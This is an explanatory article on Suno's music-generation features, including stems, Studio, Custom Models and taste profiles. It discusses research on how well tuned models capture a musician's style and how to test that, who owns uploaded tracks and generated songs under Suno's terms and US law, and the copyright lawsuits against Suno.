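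A musician who wants to replace both the guitar and the bass would be better off with Auto Split, because a single complement removes only one part. Auto Split costs 50 credits and separates the whole band into tracks, which lets the musician mute those two. Suno can separate uploaded music as well as songs made on the service, so a singer could extract the vocal from an old demo and record a new arrangement around it.

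A Pro subscriber can do all of this without Suno Studio by downloading the stems, which uses one of the month's 20 downloads, and finishing the song in a digital audio workstation (DAW), software for recording and editing music. Studio runs in the browser and combines this kind of editing with Suno's generator. According to Contrary Research, users can import a song as stems, edit them on a timeline and generate new vocal or instrumental parts.

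IT之家's *AI编曲控制台Suno Studio 2.0发布* (2026) reports that Studio 2.0, released in August 2026, added MIDI and audio effects, which brought the editor closer to a full DAW. A keyboard player can now enter a part as notes and change them later. Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026) describes an October update that detects the first beat of new clips more accurately and lets users stretch a recording to fit a song's tempo. Both changes should make it easier to line up generated parts with recorded ones.

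For someone who already owns a DAW, Studio's most valuable feature may be its unlimited downloads. Roo Knows reports that Premier subscribers can export all the separate tracks of a Studio project without using any of their 60 monthly downloads. A producer who finishes 40 songs a month in another DAW would pay $69.80 on Pro, including 20 extra downloads, but $30 on Premier.

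## What it means for a song to sound like one user

Splitting a song into stems lets a producer replace the generated drums with their own playing. A good Custom Model should make this less necessary, because the generated drums would already sound like the producer's. Suno's help page describes a Custom Model as a version of v5.5 that "sounds more like you", which would be true if the resemblance improved at all. Shulman made a stronger claim in the launch announcement, calling v5.5 a model that "fully reflects the person making it".

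Listeners could check the weak claim by ear. The strong claim is harder to assess, because a song can reflect a person through its style, the singer's voice, the person's taste or their part in making it.

### Style, voice, taste and authorship

A musician's style is the pattern in the choices they make within constraints, which is roughly how the musicologist Leonard Meyer defined it. The constraints include what an instrument can do and what a genre expects. Most rock drummers hit the snare on the second and fourth beats, so that habit doesn't distinguish one drummer from another. A snare that always lands a few hundredths of a second late is more distinctive, because the drummer could have played it on time.

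People can often hear a style without being able to define it. The pianist Dick Hyman published a book of études in the style of other jazz pianists, and described Erroll Garner's "strumming, guitar-like left hand" and Oscar Peterson's tremolos. Edwards, Maezawa and Dixon (2026) quote these descriptions in *Learning Jazz Pianist Style with Cross-Attention Conditioning*, but note that an experienced listener can recognise a great pianist within a few bars from features that are hard to describe precisely.

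Voice, in the narrow sense, is the sound of one person's singing. It depends on the singer's body as well as their choices, so a singer can move from folk to techno and still be recognisable. Suno has a separate feature for this, called Voices.

Taste is what a person likes to hear. It requires no musical ability and need not match the person's style. A drummer with a heavy touch may love delicate playing.

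Authorship depends on who made the decisions that shaped a song. Listeners can't hear it directly, and two identical recordings could have different authors. *I made this (sort of)* (2025), a musician's reflection on working with Suno and its competitor Udio, treats a prompt alone as a rather weak claim to authorship, however many credits the user spent on it. The claim is stronger when the user also selects among the results or reworks them.

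Custom Models mainly address style, and My Taste addresses taste. A song can reflect a user's style, taste or creative work without reflecting the other two. For example, a Custom Model might produce a song that is unmistakably in a songwriter's style, but that the songwriter dislikes and did almost nothing to make.

### From recordings to the person

Shulman's announcement does not spell out an argument, but the features suggest one:

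1. A person's musical identity shows in the recordings they make and the music they choose.
2. Tuning and profiling capture the features that show it.
3. Songs with those features therefore reflect the person.

Good evidence supports the first step. Edwards and colleagues trained a neural network to identify which of 20 jazz pianists was playing, using only transcriptions, which record the pitch, timing and force of each note but not the sound of the recording. It was right for 96.9% of the test tracks.

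Most recordings also contain other people's choices. One form of this is what researchers call the producer effect, where a network that seems to recognise an artist is partly recognising an album's production. Nasrullah and Zhao (2019), in *Music Artist Classification with Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured it using six albums by each of 20 artists. Their network scored 0.937 out of 1 when the test songs were new to it but could come from albums it had trained on, and 0.651 when they came from albums it had never encountered. Some of the drop may come from artists changing their style between albums.

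But 0.651 is far above the 0.05 or so that guessing among 20 artists would give, so much of what identifies an artist carries over from one album to another. Nasrullah and Zhao also point out that production can be part of an artist's style. If a musician asks for the same dry, close sound on every record, that sound is part of their style, even if an engineer placed the microphones. The first step therefore holds for many recording musicians, though the recordings may not show which features are theirs.

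We Rave You's *Suno v5.5 introduces Voice Cloning, Custom Models, and Taste Profiling* raises a good objection to the second step. Style includes decisions as well as sonic texture, and restraint, timing and arrangement are harder to encode than timbre or genre. A model might reproduce a band's guitar tone perfectly but put guitar in the first verse, where the band never uses it.

Edwards and colleagues' second experiment shows that a model can learn some of these decisions. They fine-tuned a piano music generator on about four-fifths of 57 hours of playing by 12 especially distinctive pianists, with a learned code for each pianist. The generator then continued the openings of real performances, and a classifier judged whose playing each continuation resembled. When the generator had the right pianist's code, the classifier chose that pianist 70% of the time. The rate was 37% for a generator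 fine-tuned on the same music without the codes and 25% for one with no fine-tuning. Guessing would give about 8%.

The generator produced notes rather than audio, so it could not succeed by imitating the tone of a recording. The team also trained a new classifier only on generated music and tested it on real performances. It identified the pianist in 95% of songs, so the generator must have learned some of the pianists' habits in combining notes.

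The results varied greatly, however. The match was 96% for Hank Jones and Dick Hyman but 29% for Cedar Walton. The amount of training music did not explain this, because Dave McKenna had nearly twice as much as Jones and reached only 49%. A model can also fail to reproduce a very recognisable style. The classifier easily identified Andy Laverne's real performances, yet the generator matched them just 35% of the time.

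Even a developer could miss this failure, because the generators with and without the codes were almost equally good at predicting the next note in real music. Their perplexities, roughly the number of options a model is choosing between, were 6.82 and 6.96. The difference appeared only when they generated music freely, when one kept to the pianist's style and the other drifted. Fine-tuning usually optimizes this kind of next-note prediction, so a Custom Model could do well in training without sounding much like its owner.

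Each pianist was also represented by far more music than Suno's minimum of six tracks. The least represented, Horace Parlan, had 28 songs in the collection, and the training portion averaged nearly four hours per pianist. A Custom Model's owner can upload more than six tracks, but many musicians don't have four hours of finished recordings.

Tuning a model on somebody's tracks sometimes makes no audible difference. In *Adaptable Symbolic Music Infilling with MIDI-RWKV* (2025), listeners ranked four versions of pop passages, including the originals. A model with a small LoRA adapter had an average rank of 2.81, no better than the base model's 2.78 (lower is better). State tuning, which adjusts the network's starting memory without changing its weights, improved the rank to 2.36. The listeners were judging quality, though, not resemblance to a particular musician.

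The third step is the weakest. Hyman's études have many features of other pianists' playing, but they reflect Hyman's understanding of those pianists, who did not help write them. An artist interviewed for *MultiVerse* (2026), a study of AI that adapts song lyrics to their audience, made a similar comparison with "Monet-inspired" pictures, which show Monet's influence but do not belong to him.

Suno could reply that its users do take part, since they choose the tracks, write or approve the lyrics, describe the song and throw away bad results. A bandleader can likewise make a record that reflects them without playing on it, if the musicians know their habits. The comparison is fair, but the reply depends on what users do while making the song, and they could do nearly all of that with the base model. The Custom Model adds a resemblance to earlier work, which someone who clicks Create once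 and publishes the first song gets with hardly any involvement.

The argument therefore supports "sounds more like you" for people with a recognisable catalogue, provided the tuning works for their style. It does not support "fully reflects", because six old recordings cannot contain a person's reasons for writing the next song.

### Four difficult cases

A songwriter who has released acoustic ballads for ten years might now want to write angry electronic music. A Custom Model tuned on the ballads may capture the old style so accurately that it pulls every new song back towards it. Nasrullah and Zhao list drastic changes of style among the cases where the assumption that each artist has one learnable style fails.

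My Taste may be more useful here, because the songwriter can edit it. Gilliland, a producer who also sells guides to Suno, reports in the podcast *AI Music Revolution* that users can write their own profile of up to 2,000 characters. The songwriter could describe the music they want to make next instead of waiting for their history to reflect it.

The second case is a singer who recorded six songs with one hired producer. All six use the same drum machine and reverb, and all drop the bass before the last chorus. The model cannot separate these production traits from the singer's own style. Fans may still say that the results sound like the singer, since they have never heard the singer without that production, while the singer thinks they sound like the producer. Adding home demos would help the model separate the two, but the results would probably sound less polished.

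If two members of a band write the songs and all four work out the arrangements, a Custom Model trained on the band's catalogue learns what the group does together. Its output might sound like the band without sounding like any one member. If the guitarist leaves, the model will keep producing parts like theirs. Edwards and colleagues avoided this problem by removing 22 recordings in which the pianist played with other musicians, but a band can't do that with its own albums.

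The last case is a listener who has never made music, and so has no recorded style and no tracks for a Custom Model. This listener still has a taste, and music can fit one person's taste better than another's. Mao and colleagues, who used written taste profiles to generate albums with Suno v5, measured this by taking an album's match with its intended listener and subtracting a weighted average of its match with everyone else in the study. The score was 0.41 with a generic prompt, 0.49 with a prompt written directly from the listener's information, and 0.63 with a prompt written from a profile.

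A generic prompt contains nothing about the listener, so an ideal measure of specificity would put it near zero. It scored 0.41 because the amount subtracted for matching other people is small, about 0.15 for the generic albums and 0.12 for the profiled ones. Nearly all of the improvement came from a closer match with the intended listener, which rose from 0.56 to 0.75.

For this listener, "sounds like me" can only mean "sounds like something I would choose". Such a song is worth having, but it reflects the listener's taste, as a good playlist does, more than a personal way of playing, such as a drummer's habit of hitting the snare late.

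### Musicians with a model of their own

The most relevant user study came out two years before Custom Models. In *PAGURI*, Ronchini, Comanducci and colleagues (2024) invited 24 people to generate music from text and to personalize the generator with their own audio. Most were Italian, and most were studying for a master's degree in music and acoustic engineering. Six played in a band or orchestra, and another six were producers, mastering engineers or DJs. About 70% played an instrument or sang, but only one regularly used text-to-music tools.

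Fifteen people took part in person and nine over Zoom, in sessions of about an hour. They typed prompts for AudioLDM2, an open diffusion model. They could also upload up to five audio files and tune the model on them with DreamBooth, which took 3 to 15 minutes. One participant, a DJ or producer, linked the invented word "abcdef" to a kalimba, then asked for the same kalimba with harsh digital distortion. Another, who listens to music but doesn't make it, taught the model "sas pirate metal" and tried it on a disco hit, a barking dog and a singing rubber chicken.

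After each round, the participants rated the clips from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the prompt, how well they matched expectations and how good they sounded. In total, the group wrote 304 prompts, generated 1,148 clips and personalized the model 38 times. Most people's ratings were between 3 and 4 on all three questions, and only a few people were completely satisfied.

The comments on personalization are more revealing than the ratings. Two participants thought it could preserve an artist's "signature sound". Several praised the drums and rhythm, though one of them found the harmonies dissonant. Another wanted a track that combined a personalized bass, drum kit and synth lead. The model could produce each one separately, but when it combined them, one always drowned out the others. One participant thought a riff generated after tuning was close enough to the uploaded one to risk plagiarism.

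At the end, a third of the group said they would use such a tool only for inspiration, 37.5% said they would take the audio and modify it, and others wanted more control first.

PAGURI shows that musicians wanted this kind of feature and could hear some of their own material in the results. It cannot show how much the tuning helped, because nobody did a blind comparison of tuned and untuned clips from the same prompt, and the overall ratings pool both kinds. Ronchini and colleagues did not record what people expected before they heard each clip, and they acknowledge that the group was small and not very diverse. The uploads were mostly guitar riffs, single bass or synth notes, and loops of 8 to 10 seconds, so a good result meant reproducing a sound rather than a way of writing songs. The model was also limited, and produced something like punk rock when one participant asked for a "daft punk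 style song".

Later studies have paid more attention to whether the music feels like the user's own. The musicians in *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design* (2025) wanted control over the final decisions so they could confidently claim the finished piece. *Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation* (2025) tested Rhapsody Refiner, a tool that offers variations and leaves the user in charge. Participants often regarded the songs as theirs, citing the effort they had put in. One said they would "genuinely feel bad" about passing off AI work as their own.

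In *Live Music Models* (2025), musicians used text prompts to steer a continuous stream of generated music. They enjoyed the surprises but felt more like guides than directors. One musician found the model extremely accurate with one or two prompts but less predictable with more.

None of these studies tested Custom Models, but the musicians in them linked ownership to doing the work. As a model imitates a musician more closely, the musician has less to do and so might feel less ownership of the songs. A songwriter might reply that the work is in the catalogue, which took ten years to make. Nobody seems to have asked other musicians whether they find that convincing.

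Participants in *MultiVerse* disagreed about who owned the adapted songs. An AI engineer who already used such tools claimed full ownership, while others divided it among the artist, the listener and the AI or its developers. One participant suggested that a song shaped by information about its listener becomes "audience-authored". The term fits My Taste fairly well, because the user is also the audience.

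### Hands-on tests of Custom Models

No controlled test of Custom Models appears to be public. A few people have described trying the feature on v5.5, but Suno has since retired that version, so their accounts may not apply to v6.

Gilliland built three Custom Models in the week of the launch, one for Gilliland's own band and two for "AI bands". The models reproduced arrangement, instrumentation, energy and genre habits but not the singer's voice, so Gilliland recommends pairing a Custom Model with a Persona, which supplies the voice. Gilliland also advises, much as Feld does, that 15 consistent songs will outperform 30 mixed ones. During the uploads, Suno's copyright detector blocked a song that Gilliland owned.

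The podcast does not include the uploads or any side-by-side comparisons, so listeners cannot check the resemblance Gilliland reports. The two AI bands also show that a consistent sound can exist without an identity behind it. A Custom Model may usefully keep such a band's sound consistent from song to song, but the band has no members for that sound to reflect.

Sonilo's *Suno v5.5 Custom Models*, a guide from a music AI company, is the only account with numbers. The tester uploaded eight tracks from a past project and judged eight of 12 generated songs "on-brand". With so few songs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 86%. The tester knew that every song came from the Custom Model and generated none with the base model for comparison. If the uploaded tracks were in a common style, the base model with a good description might have done as well. The guide also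 gives the number of uploaded songs as six in one place and eight in others.

A Sonilo screenshot of Suno's upload window shows a recommendation of 24 or more songs for the best results, four times the official minimum. This makes Gilliland's advice harder to follow, since many musicians would have to include their experiments to reach 24.

In a review for the music production site Dubspot, Feld writes that some other producers report that the model picked up the decay of a reverb, a preference for dry kick drums and a habit of switching to half-time in the bridge. Switching to half-time is a compositional decision, so if the reports are right, the model learned more than texture. Songwriters and producers who work with bands were less happy, because the model flattened the parts of a song that depend on lyrics and vocal performance. Feld does not identify the producers, the uploads or the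 songs. Several of the review's points, including the advice about 15 and 30 tracks, closely resemble Gilliland's, so the two accounts may not be independent.

A song can start from a musician's own recording and sound professional without sounding like that musician. In *I Uploaded My Music into AI Music Generator Suno*, Kitamura describes using Suno's Covers feature to remake tracks from the EP *Artifacts from the Labyrinth* in other genres, including math rock and Japanese idol pop. Kitamura, who is best placed to judge, found the results "devastatingly convincing" but would never have connected them with the original music. Covers are meant to change the style, so this is not evidence against Custom Models.

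### Similarity scores can reward copying

Software could compare generated songs with a user's tracks much faster than people can. The usual method converts each recording into a list of numbers, e, and measures the angle between two lists. If x is a generated song and u is an uploaded track, the similarity is

s(x, u) = e(x) · e(u) / (|e(x)| × |e(u)|)

A model would get the highest possible score, 1, by returning the uploaded track unchanged. A good new song by the same musician, in a different key and tempo, might score 0.8, so a developer who chose between two models on this score alone would pick one that copies over one that writes new songs.

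*TrueMuse* (Yu and Liu, 2026), a study of how to trace generated music back to its sources, shows signs of this. Yu and Liu tuned three open generators on small sets of clips, each representing a melody, an instrument, a musician or a genre. They then used similarity scores to search for the tuning clips among 228,000 unrelated ones. On average, the search placed 49% of the right clips in its top ten when the music came from Stable Audio Open, compared with 21% for Mustango and 14% for AudioLDM2. Yu and Liu suggest that Stable Audio Open's output stays closer to the clips it was tuned on, possibly because it memorizes them. If the same scores had been used to measure personalization, Stable Audio Open would have ranked first.

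The musician results are especially relevant to Custom Models. When Yu and Liu tuned generators on six clips of an artist instead of three, each from a different track, the share of those clips they could find fell from 35% to 21%. The generators may have learned a broader version of the artist's style and depended less on any one track, they may have captured less of the artist, or six clips may be harder to fit into a top ten than three. Any of these would lower the score, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. The score also depends heavily on which system converts the audio into numbers. The best of the four tested found 40% of clips on average, and the worst found 13%.

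A partial solution is to keep some of the artist's real songs out of the training set. Copying should make the output more similar to the uploads than to these held-out songs, whereas learning the style should bring it closer to both. Edwards and colleagues ran a similar check on their piano generator and found that its output resembled the training music less than real held-out performances did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity to the closest match in the training music was 0.20 for generated passages and 0.32 for the held-out performances.

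### A listening test that would settle it

People who know the artist are better judges. *Music Arena* (Kim and Chi, 2025) calls listening studies the gold standard for evaluating text-to-music, though an expensive one. In the basic test for Custom Models, the tester gives the same lyrics and style description to the tuned model and the base model, then takes one song from each at random instead of picking the best. Listeners who know the artist's work hear the two songs in random order and choose the one that sounds more like the artist. A choice is correct if the song came from the tuned model.

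*Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) used a similar design to check whether extra training had improved a generator, partly because automatic scores "can be gamed". For 40 descriptions, listeners compared clips generated with and without the extra training and chose the one they preferred. Both clips in a pair had the same random starting point. A test of Custom Models would only have to ask listeners a different question.

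If listeners hear no difference, every choice is a coin toss. The probability of at least 60 correct choices in 100 is then

P(X ≥ 60) = Σ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.028

where k runs from 60 to 100 and C(100, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k correct. A result of 60 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so it would be fairly good evidence of an audible difference. The difference might still be small. And if listeners could really pick the tuned song 60% of the time, a test with 100 trials would reach 60 only slightly more often than not, so a score of 57 would not prove that tuning had failed. If the true rate were 70%, the test would almost always succeed.

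The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If 100 people judged the same two songs, their answers would reveal little about the model beyond those songs. It would be better to spread 100 different pairs over, say, 20 listeners. Each listener should hear full songs or several excerpts, because style is not spread evenly through a song. Edwards and colleagues found that some passages in a performance are much more characteristic of the pianist than others.

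The songs would be cheap to generate, since a hundred requests to each model use 2,000 credits, less than a month's allowance on Pro. It would be harder to find 20 people who know an obscure artist's music well.

Beating the base model is also weak evidence that a song sounds like one user. If the style description says only "folk" and the artist plays bluegrass, listeners may choose the tuned song just because it has a banjo. A harder test would give the base model the best description the artist can write. That description could not name a famous artist, because Suno blocks direct requests for a known artist's likeness, as Brody told Axios. The hardest test would compare the artist's Custom Model with one tuned on another artist who has the same genre and, ideally, the same producer. If fans can still pick the right one, the model has learned something about the artist and not only about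 the genre or the studio. The test should use instrumentals or the same singer throughout, so that listeners can't choose by recognising a voice.

The tester could also include pairs in which one song is a real, unreleased track by the artist. Suppose fans pick the real track over the base model's song 80% of the time and the tuned song over the base model's 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the tuned model would have closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing and the real track's score. The tester should also compare the tuned songs with the uploads, because fans would also recognise a copied chorus.

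My Taste needs a different version of the test, since it isn't meant to reproduce how the user plays. Two people could type the same few words, then each rate songs made with their own profile and with the other's, without knowing which were which. If they liked the other person's songs just as much, the Magic Wand would be improving their descriptions without personalizing them.

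## Who owns the uploaded tracks and what Suno may do with them

Suno tells anyone making a Custom Model that they "must own the rights" to every song they upload. But a recorded song usually involves two copyrights, which often belong to different people.

### The song and the recording

The composition is the melody, harmony and lyrics, which stay the same whoever performs them. It belongs at first to whoever wrote it, and songwriters often transfer some or all of it to a publisher. The recording, or master, is one performance of the composition. It usually belongs at first to the people who made it, and a record contract typically transfers it to the label. Uploading a finished track copies both the composition and the recording, so the user needs rights to both.

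Suno's instructions don't separate the two, but its terms of service go into more detail. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the spring 2026 wording in *Submission Non-Infringement Warranty* (2026). The user promises that the upload and Suno's use of it will not violate anyone's rights, and that nobody else's permission is necessary. Whether a musician can keep that promise depends on their contracts and country, but four common situations show where problems arise.

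If a label owns the masters of an album, the singer can't upload it without the label's permission, even if the singer wrote every song alone. Recording new versions at home might help, but many contracts forbid that for several years, and some give the label everything the artist records during the contract, including demos.

Suppose two friends write a song together and share the composition, but one of them records it alone. Under US law, unless they have agreed otherwise, either can grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the other, as long as they share any money it earns. Suno asks for a non-exclusive licence, so an American co-writer has a reasonable case for uploading the song. But many other countries require every co-owner's consent, and Suno's phrase "own the rights" could mean sole ownership. A short written agreement between the friends would remove the doubt.

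A rapper who leases a beat online normally gets permission to release a song over it, often up to a set number of streams. The beatmaker keeps the copyright and may lease the same beat to others. The rapper owns the lyrics and the vocal performance but not the music underneath. A lease that doesn't mention machine learning probably doesn't allow the rapper to upload the song to Suno. Buying an "exclusive" beat gives the rapper that right only if the contract transfers the copyright or permits this use. Some exclusive deals only stop the beatmaker from leasing the beat again.

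A band that records a cover has the opposite problem from the singer, because it owns the recording but not the composition. US law lets the band release its version under a compulsory licence, which the songwriter can't refuse. But that licence only covers making and distributing copies to listeners, so the band would need the publisher's permission to train a music generator on the cover. It wouldn't need that permission for a traditional song in the public domain.

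With written permission from the label or publisher, the singer and the band could probably keep the promise in Suno's terms. They still wouldn't meet the instructions' requirement that they "own" everything, and ElevenLabs' stricter written rules would exclude their tracks.

### The licence Suno takes

Suno takes a licence to the uploads but does not take ownership of them. ConductAtlas' *Broad License Grant to Suno Over All Content* (2026) quotes the spring terms, which made the licence worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual and irrevocable. The licence allowed Suno to reproduce, modify and distribute what users submitted, create derivative works from it and pass those rights on to others. It also extended to Suno's successors, so a company that bought Suno would get the same rights.

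The licence is non-exclusive, so the musician can still sell or license the tracks elsewhere. But they could no longer truthfully promise a film studio or another AI company that nobody else has the right to use them.

New terms took effect on 3 September 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG, and Believe* (2026), the perpetual licence covers "any and all Content", including uploads and the songs Suno generates from them. The licence is partly for improving Suno's models. Under a separate clause, Suno needs no further permission to "train, develop, fine-tune or otherwise improve" its models with a user's submissions.

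The terms therefore let Suno train the base model on tracks that a musician uploaded for a private Custom Model. The licence also covers the Custom Model's output, so Suno could learn something about the musician's style without using the original recordings.

Listening data can go into training too. Suno's June 2026 privacy policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Use Of Content To Train AI Models* (2026), allows the company to train its models on "certain" activity information, submissions and chat messages. It does not define "certain". The activity Suno records includes what people play, according to the November 2025 version of its *Privacy Notice*.

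Suno may do less with uploads than its terms allow. It says the user data used for v6 did not include uploaded audio. However, its *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*, a training data summary required by California law, lists user content and activity information among the sources for its models. The disclosure gives a total of more than 100 million audio files. This version dates from May 2026, before v6, so both statements could be true if Suno changed its sources. Even so, the September terms would allow Suno to use uploads for its next model.

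None of these clauses mentions Custom Models. The general licence presumably applies to the six or more uploaded tracks, since they are submissions like any others. It is much less clear who owns the tuned weights, whether Suno may use them for anything besides their owner's requests, and how long it keeps the recordings. If a four-member band builds a shared model from its catalogue and then breaks up, the Premier subscriber whose account holds the model may control it, even though all four members own the music.

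### What a user can refuse or delete

Users who did not accept the new terms had to close their accounts within 30 days, by about 3 October, according to ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service* (2026). Users who stay can turn off My Taste, which stops the Magic Wand from using their profile, but Suno does not say that this keeps their listening data out of training.

The November 2025 privacy notice had no opt-out from training. It gave residents of the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom a right to object to some uses of their data, and let people request deletion by email, with exceptions. An objection from a musician in Copenhagen might therefore succeed, but the notice gave a musician in Chicago no equivalent right.

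Suno could delete a recording from its servers but keep the Custom Model trained on it. If Suno stores each Custom Model as an adapter, deleting the adapter would remove the private tuning. But if Suno had also trained the base model on the recording, its influence would be spread across weights that all users share. The reliable way to remove that influence would be to retrain the base model without the recording, which Suno has not promised to do. The licence is perpetual, so closing an account doesn't end it.

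A singer who adds a Voice to a Custom Model gives Suno biometric information as well as tracks. The June policy lets Suno use biometric information from voice recordings to train its models, and ConductAtlas (2026) summarises the separate retention limit for this information as three years after the user's last interaction.

### How Suno checks uploads

Suno (2024) announced in October that its upload process now used technology from Audible Magic, a company that identifies recordings. Such systems generally reduce a recording to a compact fingerprint and look for a match in a database of registered music. Shulman wrote in the v6 announcement that Suno now screens lyrics as well as audio.

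A fingerprint can show that a file matches a known recording, but not whether the uploader has the rights to it. It would probably catch the singer's label-owned album, but it might also block an independent musician's own album if the musician's distributor had registered it. An unreleased demo whose co-writer objects would probably pass, since the database has nothing to match. The rapper's track could fail the check because another artist released a song over the same beat.

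The screening is reportedly both too strict and too easy to evade. The songwriter's blog Jack Righteous describes users in June 2026 who said Suno had blocked their own keyboard performances, demos and instrumentals. Feld and Gilliland reported similar problems with Custom Models. Nobody has counted how often this happens. According to a summary by AI Directory, The Verge found that people could easily get around the protections and produce close imitations of popular songs.

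Both complaints can be right, because a threshold strict enough to catch more copies would also block more original music. Jack Righteous advises musicians to gather proof of ownership and contact Suno's support team. Dated project files and contracts would be sensible evidence. Passing the check does not prove that the user owns the track, and the user remains responsible for the promise in the terms.

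Suno also tries to limit imitation through its training. According to AI Musicpreneur, Brody said in June that the company deliberately leaves artists' names out of its training data labels. That should make it harder to request an artist by name, but a model can still learn how the artist's recordings sound.

### Who owns the generated songs

According to ConductAtlas's (2026) summary of the September terms, people on the free plan may use songs only for personal, non-commercial purposes and must credit Suno. Paying subscribers may sell the songs they download. The terms also assign all of Suno's rights in the output to the Pro and Premier subscribers who generate it.

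Brody told Music Business Worldwide that paying subscribers own what they generate and that Suno treats it as original. This contradicts the prediction in Dynamoi's *Suno Ends User Ownership in 2026 Pivot With WMG* (2025) that the settlement with Warner Music would replace ownership with a revocable licence. Brody added that ownership will work differently in Suno's planned products built around individual artists, because those songs will be derivative.

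But Suno can assign only the rights it has, and its terms don't guarantee that any copyright exists in the output. PCAM, a British association of composers and producers who work in media, calls the assignment "legally meaningless in practice" in *They Didn’t Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*. That is mostly right in the United States for a song that a model generated entirely. The assignment still has some value as a contract, because it should stop Suno from claiming the song as its own.

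The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that copyright requires a human author, and that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its author. It said copyright does protect human work that remains perceptible in the output, such as lyrics the user wrote, as well as a person's creative arrangement of generated material and their own changes to it.

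In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a machine cannot be the author of a work, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. But Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, so the case didn't settle how much a human must contribute.

Suppose a songwriter writes the lyrics, generates a song and replaces the drums with their own playing. The songwriter owns the lyrics and the new drum recording. The generated melody and guitar part probably belong to nobody, so another musician could reuse them with different lyrics. When registering the song in the US, the songwriter would have to disclose the generated parts and exclude them from the claim.

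### Does tuning on one's own catalogue add authorship?

Copyright protects particular expression, such as a melody or a lyric, but not a style, such as a habit of playing the snare late. A musician might feel that a song from their Custom Model deserves more protection than one from the base model because the style came from their own work, but the style's origin doesn't by itself add protection.

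A Custom Model that works well carries over such habits and generates new melodies, so it passes on little that copyright protects. If it reproduced a chorus from one of the uploads, the musician would still own that chorus, but only because they had already written it. The musician has a much stronger claim to a Cover made from their own hummed tune, because the tune survives in the result. This difference between the two features supports Hillman's claim, in *Why AI Song Generators Don’t Grant Copyright*, that the "authorship gap" in song generators comes from product design.

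The musician's best reply might be to compare the process to photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. Someone who records a catalogue, picks 15 tracks and tunes a model on them has also prepared the conditions for the result.

But the photographer could see the scene before taking the picture. A musician can't foresee the melodies a Custom Model will generate, and the Copyright Office cited such unpredictability as a reason not to treat prompts as authorship. Choosing the 15 tracks may be creative, but copyright would at most protect the selection, as in an anthology, and not every song the model later generates. Tuning alone therefore probably adds no authorship that US law would recognise, although no court appears to have ruled on a generator tuned on the claimant's own music.

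### The lawsuits over the base model

The largest dispute is over recordings that Suno's users did not upload. In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno, alleging that it had trained on their recordings without a license. They listed 560 recordings as examples of a much larger number, and asked the court to stop the training and award $150,000 for each recording infringed, according to Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*.

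Warner settled in November 2025 and licensed its music to Suno. The settlement required Suno to replace its existing models with licensed ones, which it did with v6. Warner's companies left the lawsuit in January 2026, while Universal's and Sony's licensing talks with Suno stalled, according to Music Business Worldwide.

The remaining labels later gained access to Suno's training data and searched it with technology from Audible Magic, which also screens Suno's uploads. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* reports that they asked to add 61,026 recordings to the case, calling these "only a small fraction" of the matches. The judge refused on 18 August 2026 but suggested a separate suit. The labels filed one over 60,202 recordings on 18 September, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). At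 $150,000 per recording, damages would total about $9 billion, though a court could award far less or nothing.

| Case | Filed | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony, 560 recordings | June 2024, Massachusetts | Motions that could decide the case without a trial are due on 22 June 2027 |
| Universal and Sony, 60,202 recordings | September 2026, Massachusetts | Suno asked for a pause on 30 October 2026 |
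| GEMA, the German music rights society | January 2025, Munich | Suno lost on 31 July 2026 |
| Koda, the Danish music rights society | November 2025, Copenhagen | No ruling reported |

PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno admitted it showed its models millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube with a downloading tool called YT-DLP. Suno's main defence is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Suno argues that it copied only internally, to derive statistical patterns and make a new product. It also accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

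The labels reply that Suno's songs compete with the recordings it copied. Their market dilution theory is that a large volume of generated music can harm the market even if no generated song copies an existing one. As evidence, they cite a report from the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of daily new uploads in July 2026. An upload may never be played, so that figure alone doesn't show how much human musicians lost. If the court accepts the theory, the labels won't need to find close copies among Suno's output, but Suno's position improves if the court requires harm from copies of particular songs.

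The labels also claim that Suno got the recordings by defeating YouTube's "rolling cipher", which is meant to prevent downloads. US law forbids bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, but Suno disputes that the cipher counts as such technology and that the labels have standing to sue over it. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) suggests that these allegations may also help the labels defeat the fair use defence.

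Suno has asked the court to pause the larger suit until it rules on fair use in the original one, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Under the current schedule, that ruling is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

The European cases involve the copyright in compositions. GEMA and Koda represent songwriters, composers and publishers, so their claims would remain even if Suno completely defeated the record labels in the United States. GEMA argued that Suno had used its members' songs without permission and could generate music confusingly similar to well-known ones. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) calls GEMA's victory in the Munich Regional Court a landmark, though that is a court of first instance and German rulings don't bind American judges. Koda also alleges that Suno trained on its members' music without a licence.

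Suno faced more claims in the autumn of 2026. The Canadian rights society SOCAN sued on 2 September, shortly after the publisher Round Hill filed a US claim that it says could reach $1 billion. In November, owners of rights to music by Elvis Presley and Eminem also sued (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*).

### Owning the uploads does not clear the base model

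A musician can own all the compositions and recordings used to train a Custom Model and still rely on a model whose legality is in dispute. If Suno uses LoRA, the musician's tracks train only the adapter. The base weights still come from Suno's training data, and rights in the uploads don't license that data.

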